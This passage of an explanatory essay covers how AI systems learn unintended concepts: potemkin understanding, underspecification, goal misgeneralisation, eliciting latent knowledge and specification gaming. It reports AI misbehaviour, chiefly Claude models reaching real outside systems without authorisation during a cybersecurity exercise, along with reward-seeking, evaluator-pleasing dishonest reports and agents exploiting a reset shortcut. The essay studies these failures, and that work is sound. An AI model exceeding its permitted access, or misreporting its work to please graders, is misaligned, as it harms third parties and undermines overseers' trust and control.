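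*Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions* (Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues, 1991) extended the approach to polynomials. Suppose the program computes a polynomial of degree at most d, in arithmetic modulo a large prime. To find the polynomial's value at x, one can run the program at x + r, x + 2r and so on up to x + (d + 1)r. These d + 1 values determine the polynomial along that line, including at x. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* relates self-correction to error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it from a damaged copy. A table of a linear function's values has the same kind of redundancy, because each entry can be computed from many different pairs of other entries.

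### Why "cannot be undone" is different

Self-correction requires a way to replace any input with others that each look like a random draw, and a formula that computes the original's right answer from the replacements' right answers. Computer scientists call this property *random self-reducibility*. Nobody has found this property for the concept "cannot be undone".

One way to combine actions is to carry them out one after another. Overwriting a file and then renaming a folder is irreversible if either step is, as long as neither step affects whether the other can be undone. Since renaming is reversible, the right answer for the pair is also the right answer for the overwrite. But the pair contains the overwrite, so an assistant that doesn't treat overwriting as irreversible will probably go ahead with the pair too. In the multiplication example, by contrast, 72,345 on its own carries no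 information about 12,345, so the fault at 12,345 isn't especially likely to affect it.

A tester can also check weaker relations. For example, changing a file's name should not change whether its loss is permanent, so the tester can rename the file and see whether the assistant behaves differently. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) describes this method, *metamorphic testing*, which checks expected relations between outputs when no answer key is available. It can expose an assistant that reacts to irrelevant details, but our assistant would pass because it would overwrite the file whatever its name.

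### What exams assume about people

Teachers also rely on pupils making only certain kinds of errors. A pupil who forgets to carry will get almost any sum that requires carrying wrong, so one or two such sums expose the mistake. No exam includes a question to catch pupils who add numbers below 57 correctly but answer 5 for larger ones, because pupils don't make that error.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, make this assumption explicit. An *interpretation* of a concept is a function that classifies every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. Let f* be the correct interpretation and F the set of interpretations that people might have. A *keystone set* S is a minimal set of items such that, for every f in F,

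if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

In Goldman and Kearns's terms, S is a teaching sequence for f* in the class F, with no unnecessary examples. A person who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to catch the mistake. If language models can have interpretations outside F, they may answer every question in S correctly and still have the wrong concept. "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" calls this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

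Their experiment used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as "slant rhyme", "Pareto optimality" and "sunk cost fallacy". The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL and two from DeepSeek, V3 and R1. The authors marked 94.2% of the definitions as correct. They then gave the models three kinds of task:

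- classification, which meant judging whether an example was an instance of the concept;
- generation, which meant producing an instance that met certain constraints; and
- editing, which meant changing an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance.

Economics PhD students, behavioural scientists, the authors or a program supplied the labels, depending on the field and the task. After defining a concept correctly, the models still got 40% of both the generation and the editing tasks wrong. For classification, the paper reports a rate of 0.55, where 1 means guessing, which corresponds to about 28% wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at generation, with 23% wrong, and Qwen2-VL was the worst, with 62%. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, tried to rhyme "out" with "soft", and then correctly said that the two words don't rhyme.

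Mancoridis and colleagues tried a longer exam that also required several correct classifications before crediting a model with the concept. Models that passed it were only modestly more likely to answer all ten further questions correctly. That standard is strict, however, since a model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

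### The automated lower bound and its critics

The same paper uses an automated test that needs no human labels. A model answers a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, then writes and answers five new questions about the same concept. In a separate query, it judges whether each answer is correct. The researchers also ask it for slightly wrong answers, so that it can't do well just by approving everything.

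Across nine models, the resulting rate was 0.62, again on a scale where 1 means guessing, so the models' judgements differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time. The paper calls this a lower bound. If a model rejects its own answer, it made a mistake in either answering or judging, but if it approves a wrong answer, the test misses the mistake. In one example, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then rejected the answer. This inconsistency doesn't necessarily mean that Claude misunderstood cousinhood, since a slip in counting generations would have the same effect.

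The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* disputes the assumption about people. It argues that students often memorise a definition without being able to apply it, and that the paper has no human baseline to show how often this happens. The post also criticises the paper for doubling error rates, which makes them look worse than they are. However, it mistakenly halves the generation and editing rates as well, although the paper reports scaling only the classification rates.

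The missing human baseline weakens the claim that the models fail in ways no human would, but it matters less to somebody testing an assistant. A new employee might also recite "ask before anything irreversible" and then save over the only copy of a contract, so reciting a rule is poor evidence that either a person or an assistant will follow it at work.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, question the conclusion that a model has no understanding of a concept it can explain but misapplies. They argue that a language model contains many partly independent mechanisms, so one may produce a good explanation while another controls the behaviour. For example, when Claude adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is around 92 and another works out that it ends in 5, which together give 95. When asked how it did this, Claude describes the schoolbook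 method of carrying the 1. A failure may therefore mean that a sound mechanism was inactive or that others overrode it. This is a good objection to saying that GPT-4o has no grasp of rhyme. But it makes definitions even less suitable as keystones, because if separate mechanisms handle defining and applying, defining a concept correctly is weak evidence of being able to apply it.

### Results on newer models

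The 2025 experiment tested models that are now far behind the best. Several 2026 studies examine related gaps in newer models, but none repeats the original benchmark.

Mancoridis and Hitzig asked ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, to produce material with a stated property and then judge whether it had that property. The tests covered 491 concepts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when asked for a valid example of a concept and 0.67 when asked for an invalid one.

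Surprisingly, the models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more of a set of physician-confirmed medical mistakes. This pattern held across models, but within a single model, consistency did not predict which concepts would cause problems. The association is tentative because it rests on only ten models, but it is still a reason not to treat self-agreement as a sign of correctness, since a model can apply the same wrong concept when it writes and when it checks.

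Stronger models can nearly close some gaps. *ROSE* (2026) asked models to count the targets in part of an image and, separately, to click on exactly those targets. When GPT-5.5 counted correctly, it also clicked correctly 95.8% of the time, whereas Qwen3.6-Plus often clicked incorrectly even after counting correctly. GPT-5.5's remaining inconsistencies were most common when the right action was to click on nothing or on every target in the region. An average over ordinary cases would hide this weakness at the extremes.

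Models can also fail to apply information they have. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) studied long conversations in which models develop ideas under constraints. Under pressure, Gemini 3.1 Pro broke constraints it could still recall in about 25% of cases, according to one automated judge (95% interval, 17% to 36%). *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, separated missing knowledge from failure to apply it. On the questions that demanded the most application, eight models scored only 63% to 94% even when given the required knowledge. Adding a statement of how to apply that knowledge raised their scores by 3 to 15 percentage points.

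These figures suggest that in some tasks a correct definition now predicts behaviour better than it used to. They do not show that the errors of newer models fall within a known, limited set, which a keystone set requires. The file assistant, which applies its rule correctly in 99.998% of cases, would look excellent in any of these studies.

### Testing a concept in many contexts

Another approach is to design the test around the concept. In *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, Odouard and Mitchell (2022) argue that understanding a concept means being able to use it in varied contexts, so a test should deliberately vary the contexts instead of drawing more examples from the same source.

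They studied two neural networks that solve puzzles from RAVEN, a dataset modelled on a well-known intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of shapes with one entry missing, and the solver picks the missing entry from eight options. After training on 30,000 puzzles, the networks scored 73% and 89% on 10,000 ordinary test puzzles. Odouard and Mitchell then wrote new puzzles about two ideas that the training puzzles had also involved, sameness and progression:

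| Network | Ordinary test | Sameness puzzles | Progression puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRNet | 73% | 49% | 44% |
| SCL | 89% | 62% | 68% |

For example, both networks could recognise that the colour stayed the same along a row but failed a puzzle in which each inner shape matched the shape around it. The new puzzles may also have been harder in other ways. The researchers designed them to be easy for people but had not yet tested them on people. In a smaller study, a program for solving a different kind of grid puzzle had an accuracy of 19% on the original test, 29% on 14 variations of "top and bottom", and 8% (one correct answer) on 12 variations of "boundary".

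Networks can also do well on RAVEN by using a rule that an exam writer would not expect from a pupil. RAVEN's creators made the wrong options by changing one attribute of the right answer at a time, so the most common value of each attribute usually pointed to the right answer. Networks that saw only the eight options, without the puzzle, scored over 90%. The two networks in the table scored each option separately, so they could not use this shortcut.

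For "irreversible", a tester might include a sent email, a published price, a deleted database record, an expired domain name and an overwritten file. This would expose the file assistant's fault immediately. The method works well when errors affect whole contexts, so that one example from each is enough. It does not help find a fault that appears only in an unusual combination of circumstances within a context, or in a context that isn't on the list.

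### Does a preference for simplicity restrict errors enough?

Training may already restrict the possible errors, so developers may not need to do so themselves. Many researchers think that training a neural network favours simple functions over complicated ones that fit the data equally well. A rule with an arbitrary exception is more complicated than the same rule without it, as quus is more complicated than plus. If this bias towards simplicity is strong enough, we might be able to ignore such exceptions.

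We can make this idea more precise by counting the bits needed to write down a rule. Picking out one input from a million takes about 20 bits, so an arbitrary exception for one input makes a rule about 20 bits longer. A system that always learned the shortest description of its training data would never add an exception that the data didn't require.

But the same preference can leave out a clause that the developers want. Suppose that adding "or overwriting an only copy" to the rule "ask before deleting" takes 60 bits, and that the training data contain 50,000 correctly labelled actions. Without the clause, the description has to list each overwrite of an only copy as an exception, at about 16 bits each. Listing three overwrites takes 48 bits, which is shorter than the clause, but listing four takes 64 bits, which is longer. If the data contain no such overwrites, the rule without the clause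 is the shortest description, and a stronger preference for simplicity makes the wrong rule more likely. The 60-bit figure is invented, but the trade-off arises whenever the intended rule is longer than a rival that fits the same data.

For simplicity to make a finite test sufficient, someone would have to show that

- there is a measure of simplicity that researchers can apply to trained networks without already knowing how they treat the untested cases;
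- training reliably produces one of the simplest functions, by that measure, that fit the data;
- the specification is one of those functions; and
- the test includes at least one case on which the specification differs from each of the others.

The choice of simplicity measure matters. What counts as simple depends on the vocabulary, as Goodman's "grue" shows, and a network may not represent actions in the terms its developers use. Experiments can provide evidence that training favours simple functions. But the test must still be a teaching sequence for the specification, and constructing one requires knowing which other functions training might have produced.

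## How trained models come to learn a different concept

Suppose the developers train the file assistant by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward for each. The assistant gets 1 when it chooses correctly between asking and going ahead, and 0 when it doesn't. Its training data contain 40,000 actions, of which 800 are permanent deletions and none overwrites the only copy of a file.

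After each batch of actions, the training algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make rewarded choices more likely. An assistant that always asks before deleting earns 40,000 points on these data, and so does one that always asks before doing anything irreversible. Because both rules earn the same reward, training doesn't push the assistant from one to the other, and once it reliably follows either, there are hardly any errors left to correct. What it would do with an only copy is a side effect of adjustments that improved its handling of other actions.

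The rule the model learns therefore depends on the training method. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, attribute the outcome partly to random effects, such as the initial parameter values, and partly to *inductive biases*, the tendencies of a model and its training algorithm to favour some rules over others that fit the data equally well. If every deletion in the data uses a command called "delete", the assistant can follow the narrower rule by recognising that word, but to follow the intended rule it must work out whether another copy exists. Training may well reach the narrower rule first, and nothing in the data would then correct it.

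Training could still end with either rule even if it includes a few overwrites. If one training action in 50,000 overwrites the only copy of some data, the narrower rule earns an average reward of 0.99998 instead of 1, and training rarely reaches the exact maximum.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, although earlier researchers had studied versions of it. They varied the random seed, which determines the chance elements of training and ideally should not matter, to test whether predictors with equal scores on ordinary held-out data behave alike elsewhere.

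In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, on the same ImageNet photographs with different random seeds. On ordinary held-out photographs the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then ran *stress tests*, which use inputs designed to probe a particular aspect of behaviour. On heavily pixelated photographs the average was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The ordinary scores did little to predict which copies would do better on the stress tests, because the correlation between the two sets of scores was too weak to distinguish from zero.

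The evidence for underspecification is the spread among the copies, not the fall from 76% to 20%, because pixelation removes information and could have hurt every copy equally. If a misleading pattern in the training data were the whole explanation, identical training should produce much the same defect each time. D'Amour and colleagues describe one such pattern, in which doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged to be cancerous. Any classifier that fitted those images as well as possible would use the ink. With underspecification, a predictor that works as intended can score just as well as the others, but nothing in the training procedure favors it.

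The researchers found similar differences among ten models that detect diabetic eye disease, which differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training. Two of these models predicted probabilities that matched actual diagnoses about equally well on images from four types of camera in the training data, but one model's predictions matched clearly better than the other's on images from a fifth type. The fifth type supplied only 287 images, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

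Developers could likewise train 50 file assistants and check whether they all treat the only copy of a file the same way. If the assistants disagreed, that would show that the training data had not determined how to treat such a file. Agreement would be less informative, because all 50 might share a bias towards the word "delete".

### Competence without the intended goal

When the file assistant overwrites the only copy of a file, it finds the right folder, uses the right command and saves the new version correctly. This skill distinguishes goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation, from a loss of competence, in which the system no longer does anything useful.

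Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. The player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and skilfully made its way to the end of the level.

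They then trained more agents with the coin in a random place on some levels. Moving it on just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results, and moving it more often helped further.

Langosco and colleagues also tested which unintended goal the original agent had learned, since the coin had always been next to a wall and "go to the wall" fitted the training levels too. When they made the wall passable, the agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. Yet the *critic*, which estimates future reward and guides the agent's training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The two components had learned different concepts, neither of which involved the coin.

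A tester who only counted coins could easily have missed the problem, because the count might look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later version of the experiment in which a standard agent got the moved coin on 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava. The standard agent ran into many coins on its way and continued past those it missed.

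To distinguish goal misgeneralisation precisely from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable a system's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it were following some rule without a goal. They count a failure as goal misgeneralisation if the reward is low and the path is more probable under the goal explanation. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability above 99.9% that an agent that walked to the goal's old position was goal-directed. For an agent that had memorised a route and got lost when its starting point moved, the probability was about 7%. The method requires a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

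The 2022 paper by Shah and colleagues describes an agent that fails in both ways. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. During training, a partner often visited them in the correct order, so the agent could do well by following the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and collected repeated penalties, although it could observe its own past rewards. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. The competent failure was worse, since getting stuck earns roughly nothing, whereas following the wrong partner scored far below acting at random.

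These agents were far simpler than current models. Shah and colleagues also point out that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens.

### How rare the separating cases can be

The CoinRun result suggests that it may be enough for a small share of levels to separate the two goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) investigated how small that share, α, can be. If the reward on each level runs from 0 to 1, an agent that always pursues the unintended goal loses at most 1 on each separating level and nothing on the others, where that goal also leads to the best possible behaviour. Its average reward is therefore at most α below the best possible average. Training that can stop anywhere within ε of the best can stop with this agent if α ≤ ε.

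Their first theorem proves that this outcome is possible, but it doesn't model inductive biases, so it gives no probability for the outcome. For the file assistant, where α is 1/50,000, training would have to come within 0.00002 of the maximum average reward to exclude the narrower rule.

In their experiments a mouse moved through computer-generated mazes. The researchers varied α from 0.001% to 10%, added runs with 0% and 100% for comparison, and then evaluated each mouse on separating levels only. Ordinary training drew levels at random from a fixed mixture. It needed a surprisingly large share of separating levels in two of the three tasks:

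| Task | Intended goal | Unintended goal | Share at which ordinary training worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, the mouse still did well on the levels that made up most of its training. With α at 1%, a test drawn from the same mixture would contain one separating level in a hundred, so a mouse that always ran to the corner would lose at most one percentage point.

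The proposed remedy is to train on levels where the agent does badly compared with what is possible. The *regret* of an agent on a level is

regret = the best average reward that any agent could get on the level − the average reward that this agent gets

*Minimax-regret* training pairs the agent with an adversary, a program that picks the mixture of levels with the highest regret, and the agent learns to make that regret as small as possible. A level on which nobody can reach the cheese gives a low reward but no regret, so there is no point in repeating it. Regret is high on a level where the mouse runs to the corner even though the cheese is elsewhere. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can raise regret by supplying levels with the cheese away from the corner, and it needs no information about the unintended goal to do so.

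Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works in the ideal case. An agent that can see which level it is on could in principle act optimally on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets worst-case regret within ε of zero, the agent's regret is at most ε on every mixture of levels, including mixtures of only separating levels. The proof assumes that the adversary can reach those levels and that the reward on them is correct.

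In practice, the adversary has to find the levels and estimate the regret. The simpler of the two adversaries tested sampled new levels from the original mixture, stored those with the highest estimated regret and replayed them in training. The more advanced adversary also made small edits to stored levels. For each adversary, the researchers tried two ways to determine the best possible reward on a level. They used either the highest reward the mouse had obtained there or the exact value from a program that solved the maze.

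Regret-based training usually picked separating levels much more often than they occurred in the mixture. In the corner task, every version worked when separating levels made up 1% of the mixture, a tenth of the share ordinary training needed, and some worked with even fewer. The editing adversary with exact answers worked in all three tasks at every positive share, down to one level in 100,000.

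The other versions each failed when separating levels fell below some share of the mixture, because an adversary cannot replay a level it has hardly ever sampled. With no separating levels in the mixture, even the best version failed unless its edits could create some. In the keys-and-chests task, the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best possible reward from experience. It used the highest reward so far as its estimate, but the mouse was unlikely to find a high reward by chance in levels with many keys and few chests. The estimate was therefore too low, and the adversary underestimated the regret.

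One level in 100,000 is rarer than the file assistant's overwrites, which is encouraging. But the exact answers came from a maze-solving program, and nobody has an equivalent for office work. The developers would also need an adversary that can create files with no other copy, and a reward that is correct when the assistant overwrites one. If the labels count "save file" as harmless, going ahead without asking earns full reward, so the regret is zero and nothing steers the adversary toward overwrites.

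### When the developers cannot check the answer

Developers might instead train the assistant to tell them what it has done. Suppose that after each job it has to report whether the company can still recover every file it changed, and the developers mark the report against the company's backup records. The records are right throughout training, but later a backup tape fails and they still list a good copy. The assistant has read the error message. An honest assistant would report that a file can't be recovered, while one that had learned to give the answer the developers would mark as correct would report that every file can be, though both would have earned full marks in training.

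*Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training an AI system to report what it believes, including about things its developers cannot observe. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define the problem mathematically and prove that feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee success. They call an answer honest if it gives the value that the system itself considers most probable, and they call a system that gives the evaluator's best guess an *evaluation simulator*.

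Their main theorem assumes that

- the training reward depends on whether an answer matches the evaluator's best guess;
- the evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations but does make some in other situations; and
- the training strategy is *indifferent* between systems that perform optimally in all the training situations, meaning that it may produce any of them.

Under these assumptions, training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. The proof starts from a more general result, which also covers cases like CoinRun. Suppose two goals lead to the same best behaviour in every training situation but to very different behaviour in some other situation. A strategy that may produce any optimal system may then produce one that pursues the wrong goal in that other situation. Honest reporting and simulating the evaluator are two such goals.

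The theorem also assumes that each question is about the value of a variable, such as whether a copy exists. It further assumes that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, and that the system is not mistaken about what it observes. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system might conceptualise the world quite differently, in which case it may be unclear what an honest answer would be.

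A training strategy that produced an honest system in all but one of a billion runs would still fail to guarantee honesty, so the theorem does not show that honesty is unlikely. The theorem is also narrower than the paper's abstract suggests, because it assumes indifference, while the abstract refers to any feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour. Real training has inductive biases, and a shared bias towards the word "delete" among the 50 file assistants would be an example. It might be easier for a network to report its own estimate than to model the evaluator's as well, in which case training on behaviour alone would tend to produce honesty. The bias could also work against honesty. The theorem does not address which is more likely, and we would need experiments to find out.

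A companion result covers the case where the evaluator does make mistakes in training and a system can learn their pattern. Every system that performs optimally is then an evaluation simulator, because only a simulator also gives the wrong answers that the evaluator rewards. The fault in this case is in the proxy, because training has followed it exactly.

### Real systems that models treated as simulated

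Anthropic's own tests provide a possible case from current models. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, involving four Claude models, in which a model gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during a cybersecurity exercise. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real, and had recklessly pursued their tasks.

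The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic later showed each computer output from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly described only about 1% of them that way. Inability to recognise the evidence is therefore a poor explanation for the model's behaviour.

Anthropic also edited the record of the run and let the model continue from there. When Anthropic added stronger signs that the target was real just before the model committed to a harmful plan, the share of continuations in which the model remarked that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead in about 45% of continuations, as it had without the stronger signs. When Anthropic added a line identifying the target as a live host on the public internet, the model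 always dropped that route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

This behaviour would fit a rule such as "stop if somebody says plainly that the system is real". In training tasks where every system is simulated, that rule and "do not harm real systems" always lead to the same actions, just as the coin was always at the end of the level during training in CoinRun. Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards concluding that they are in a simulation because many of their training environments are simulations.

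However, the evidence does not establish that the model had learned this rule, or any single rule. Anthropic found no definitive root cause. Mild forms of the biased reasoning appeared in training. If the rewards had encouraged them, one might expect them to become more common as training went on, but they did not. The model's behavior also depended on what it had just been doing, so a description of the learned concept would have to include that. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped the model immediately in 90% of continuations when the reminder came last, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

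Claude Opus 4.7 did something similar for a different reason. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. It acted against the target in about 69% of continuations from its unedited record. Adding further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference (67%). A notice that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and most of those cases involved only harmless reading. An explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero. Someone who knew only that both models had broken into real systems might have concluded that they had learned the same faulty concept.

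These experiments are good evidence of how each model was disposed to act in the circumstances tested, but weaker evidence of what it would do elsewhere. Edited records may not reproduce the original conditions, and a model that resumes partway through a harmful run may continue it partly because the run was already harmful. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that combined mixed signals about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

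### Larger models and broader data

Many of these failures may become less common as models grow and their training data cover more situations. A larger model can represent a more complicated rule, such as one about whether a file has another copy, and broader data leave fewer situations where an unintended rule goes uncorrected. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that developers still get better performance from larger models, but call capabilities "jagged" because leading systems still fail at some tasks that seem simple.

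The experiments of D'Amour and colleagues already gave this view some support in 2020. They compared the ResNet-50 copies with 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier first trained on a much larger set of images. Two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings, while two BiT copies disagreed on 25%. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the rates were 16% and 6%. The comparison somewhat overstates the larger model's consistency, because all the BiT copies shared their first stage of training. BiT's scores also varied less than ResNet-50's on pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points rather than 2.4, but they varied more on images with altered contrast, at 1.9 points rather than 0.8, though BiT was far more accurate on those images.

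The strongest recent evidence for broader data comes from Anthropic. Some of its training tasks teach a model to respect boundaries, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only if it accepts failure without trying to work around the obstacle. Anthropic compared the released Mythos 5 with a version that started from the same point midway through training but had more of these tasks. It scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10. The average was about 5.2 at the shared starting point, 4.1 for the released model and 2.8 for the version with the extra tasks.

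Newer models also did better in a simulated version of the incidents. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But the older Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 21%, so the improvement was not steady. An automated auditor was trying to provoke the behaviour, so these figures don't estimate how often it happens in use.

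Extra tasks about boundaries help in the same way as the levels with a moved coin, because they are designed to reward the intended behaviour in cases where a rival concept would lead to the wrong behaviour. More data of the usual kind may help much less. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained the mouse in the dish task for substantially longer on the same mixture of levels, ordinary training became only slightly more robust.

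Developers also have to notice that the additional data matter. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version with a few early boundary tasks and another without them. The second version was also penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. It did slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version and now considers removing the boundary tasks a mistake.

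Broad data can also fail to remove one kind of unintended concept. "Go right" fails as soon as the coin moves, but "do whatever the grader rewards" gets full reward on every training task, however varied the tasks are. *Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post, uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes such reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. This is a hypothesis from a toy model, so it doesn't outweigh Anthropic's experiment, but it is a reason not to assume that more variety always helps.

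Distinguishing a reward-seeker from a helpful system requires a case in which the grader and the user want different things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains why changing only a model's beliefs about the grader is not enough. If a model learns that its grader prefers a certain programming style and starts using it, the model may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like that style too. The paper proposes giving the model contrasting beliefs about what the grader and users want, then seeing which it follows. The developers of the file assistant could train it further to believe that graders mark down questions about overwriting even though the company wants it to ask them, and then tell it to save over the only copy of a file.

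## How specification gaming makes rare cases common

So far the file assistant has overwritten the only copy of a file about once in 50,000 actions, because that is how often the company's work calls for it. That frequency can change completely when a person or a training algorithm searches for high scores. If the proxy gives some bad outputs high scores, the search tends to find them, however rare they were before, and this specification gaming can turn a rare error into the usual result.

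### Choosing the highest score

Suppose a language model writes scripts that tidy up a company's server, and a second model, the scorer, rates each script from 0 to 1. On almost every script, the scorer's rating is identical to an expert's, and these ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9. But one script in 50,000 makes the server very tidy by overwriting the only copy of a file. The scorer rates that script 1, while the expert rates it 0.

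If the company generates one script for each job and runs it, it runs a harmful one once in 50,000 jobs. With *best-of-n selection*, it generates n candidates and runs the one with the highest score. The chosen script is then harmful whenever at least one of the candidates is, which has probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is 1/50,000.

| Candidates | Chance of choosing a harmful script | Scorer's average rating of chosen script | Expert's average rating of chosen script |
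|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 18% | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 50,000 | 63% | 0.96 | 0.33 |

The same formula gave a tester's chance of encountering a fault in n random tests. Here, the company runs the harmful script whenever it appears.

The best of 100 scripts is about twice as good as a typical one, but with more searching the expert's rating falls while the scorer's keeps rising. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the true performance of real models similarly started to fall once training had moved them too far from their starting point.

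Checking the scorer beforehand would probably not have helped. Someone who compared it with the expert on 1,000 typical scripts would have a 98% chance of finding no disagreements.

The size of the error matters as well as its frequency. Suppose the scorer overrated the harmful script by less, so that one script in 1,000 was good enough to outscore it. The chance of choosing a harmful script would then never exceed about 0.7%, and would be close to zero with 10,000 candidates, because a better script would almost always be among them.

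Selection also makes the fault easier to find. If the company always picks from 50,000 candidates, an expert who reads five of the chosen scripts has a better than 99% chance of seeing a harmful one. But the expert still has to judge the scripts by a standard that doesn't contain the same error.

### Low reward error and high regret

Reinforcement learning from human feedback involves a similar search. Developers first train a *reward model* to predict how people would rate an output, then train the assistant to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. They can measure the reward model's average error on typical data, but they care about *regret*, which here means how much less true reward the trained assistant gets than the best *policy*, or rule for choosing actions.

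Suppose the assistant has to save a new version of a file that has no other copy. Saving it under a new name has a true reward of 0.9, and overwriting the old version has a true reward of 0. The reward model gives the first action the correct reward but gives the second a reward of 1. If overwriting makes up one in 50,000 of the actions in the data, the reward model's expected error is only 0.00002. But a policy that maximises the learned reward overwrites the file every time, so its regret is 0.9.

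An accurate enough reward model would prevent this. Let ε be the expected error, and let m be the lowest probability that any available action has in the data. The regret can't exceed the error on the best action plus the error on the action that the reward model prefers, and each of these errors counts towards ε with a weight of at least m. So, for a single choice like this one,

regret ≤ ε / m

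In the example, ε and m are both 1/50,000, so the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, the developers would have to reduce the expected error to 1/500,000.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove similar results for tasks with many steps. If the data distribution covers everything the assistant could do, a low enough expected error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model with that error can produce a policy with high regret. The distribution only has to make some bad behaviour rare enough. They also show that similar problems remain when developers penalise the assistant for departing from a reference policy.

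These results show only what can happen. A reward model with a low average error may make its mistakes where they do no harm, and training may never find the action that it overrates. Training can also go wrong even when the intended behaviour earns the highest reward. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes an experiment in which small agents were rewarded for keeping simulated needs satisfied. Solving the task was the best policy under that reward, but the agents learned to press a button that reset their needs with little effort, and they stopped solving the task.

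The same paper tests whether it helps to choose the reward function by search, keeping whichever one best serves the designers' goal. When the researchers retrained agents with the chosen reward and a free reset action that was absent during the search, learning collapsed, and the agents did worse than those given only the task reward. The search did not select against this weakness, since no candidate reward had lost points for it.

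### Penalising departures from a reference policy

Developers often limit the search by penalising a model for departing from a *reference policy*, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The standard measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the new model produces output x with probability P(x), and the reference model with probability Q(x), then

KL(P‖Q) = the sum, over all outputs x, of P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

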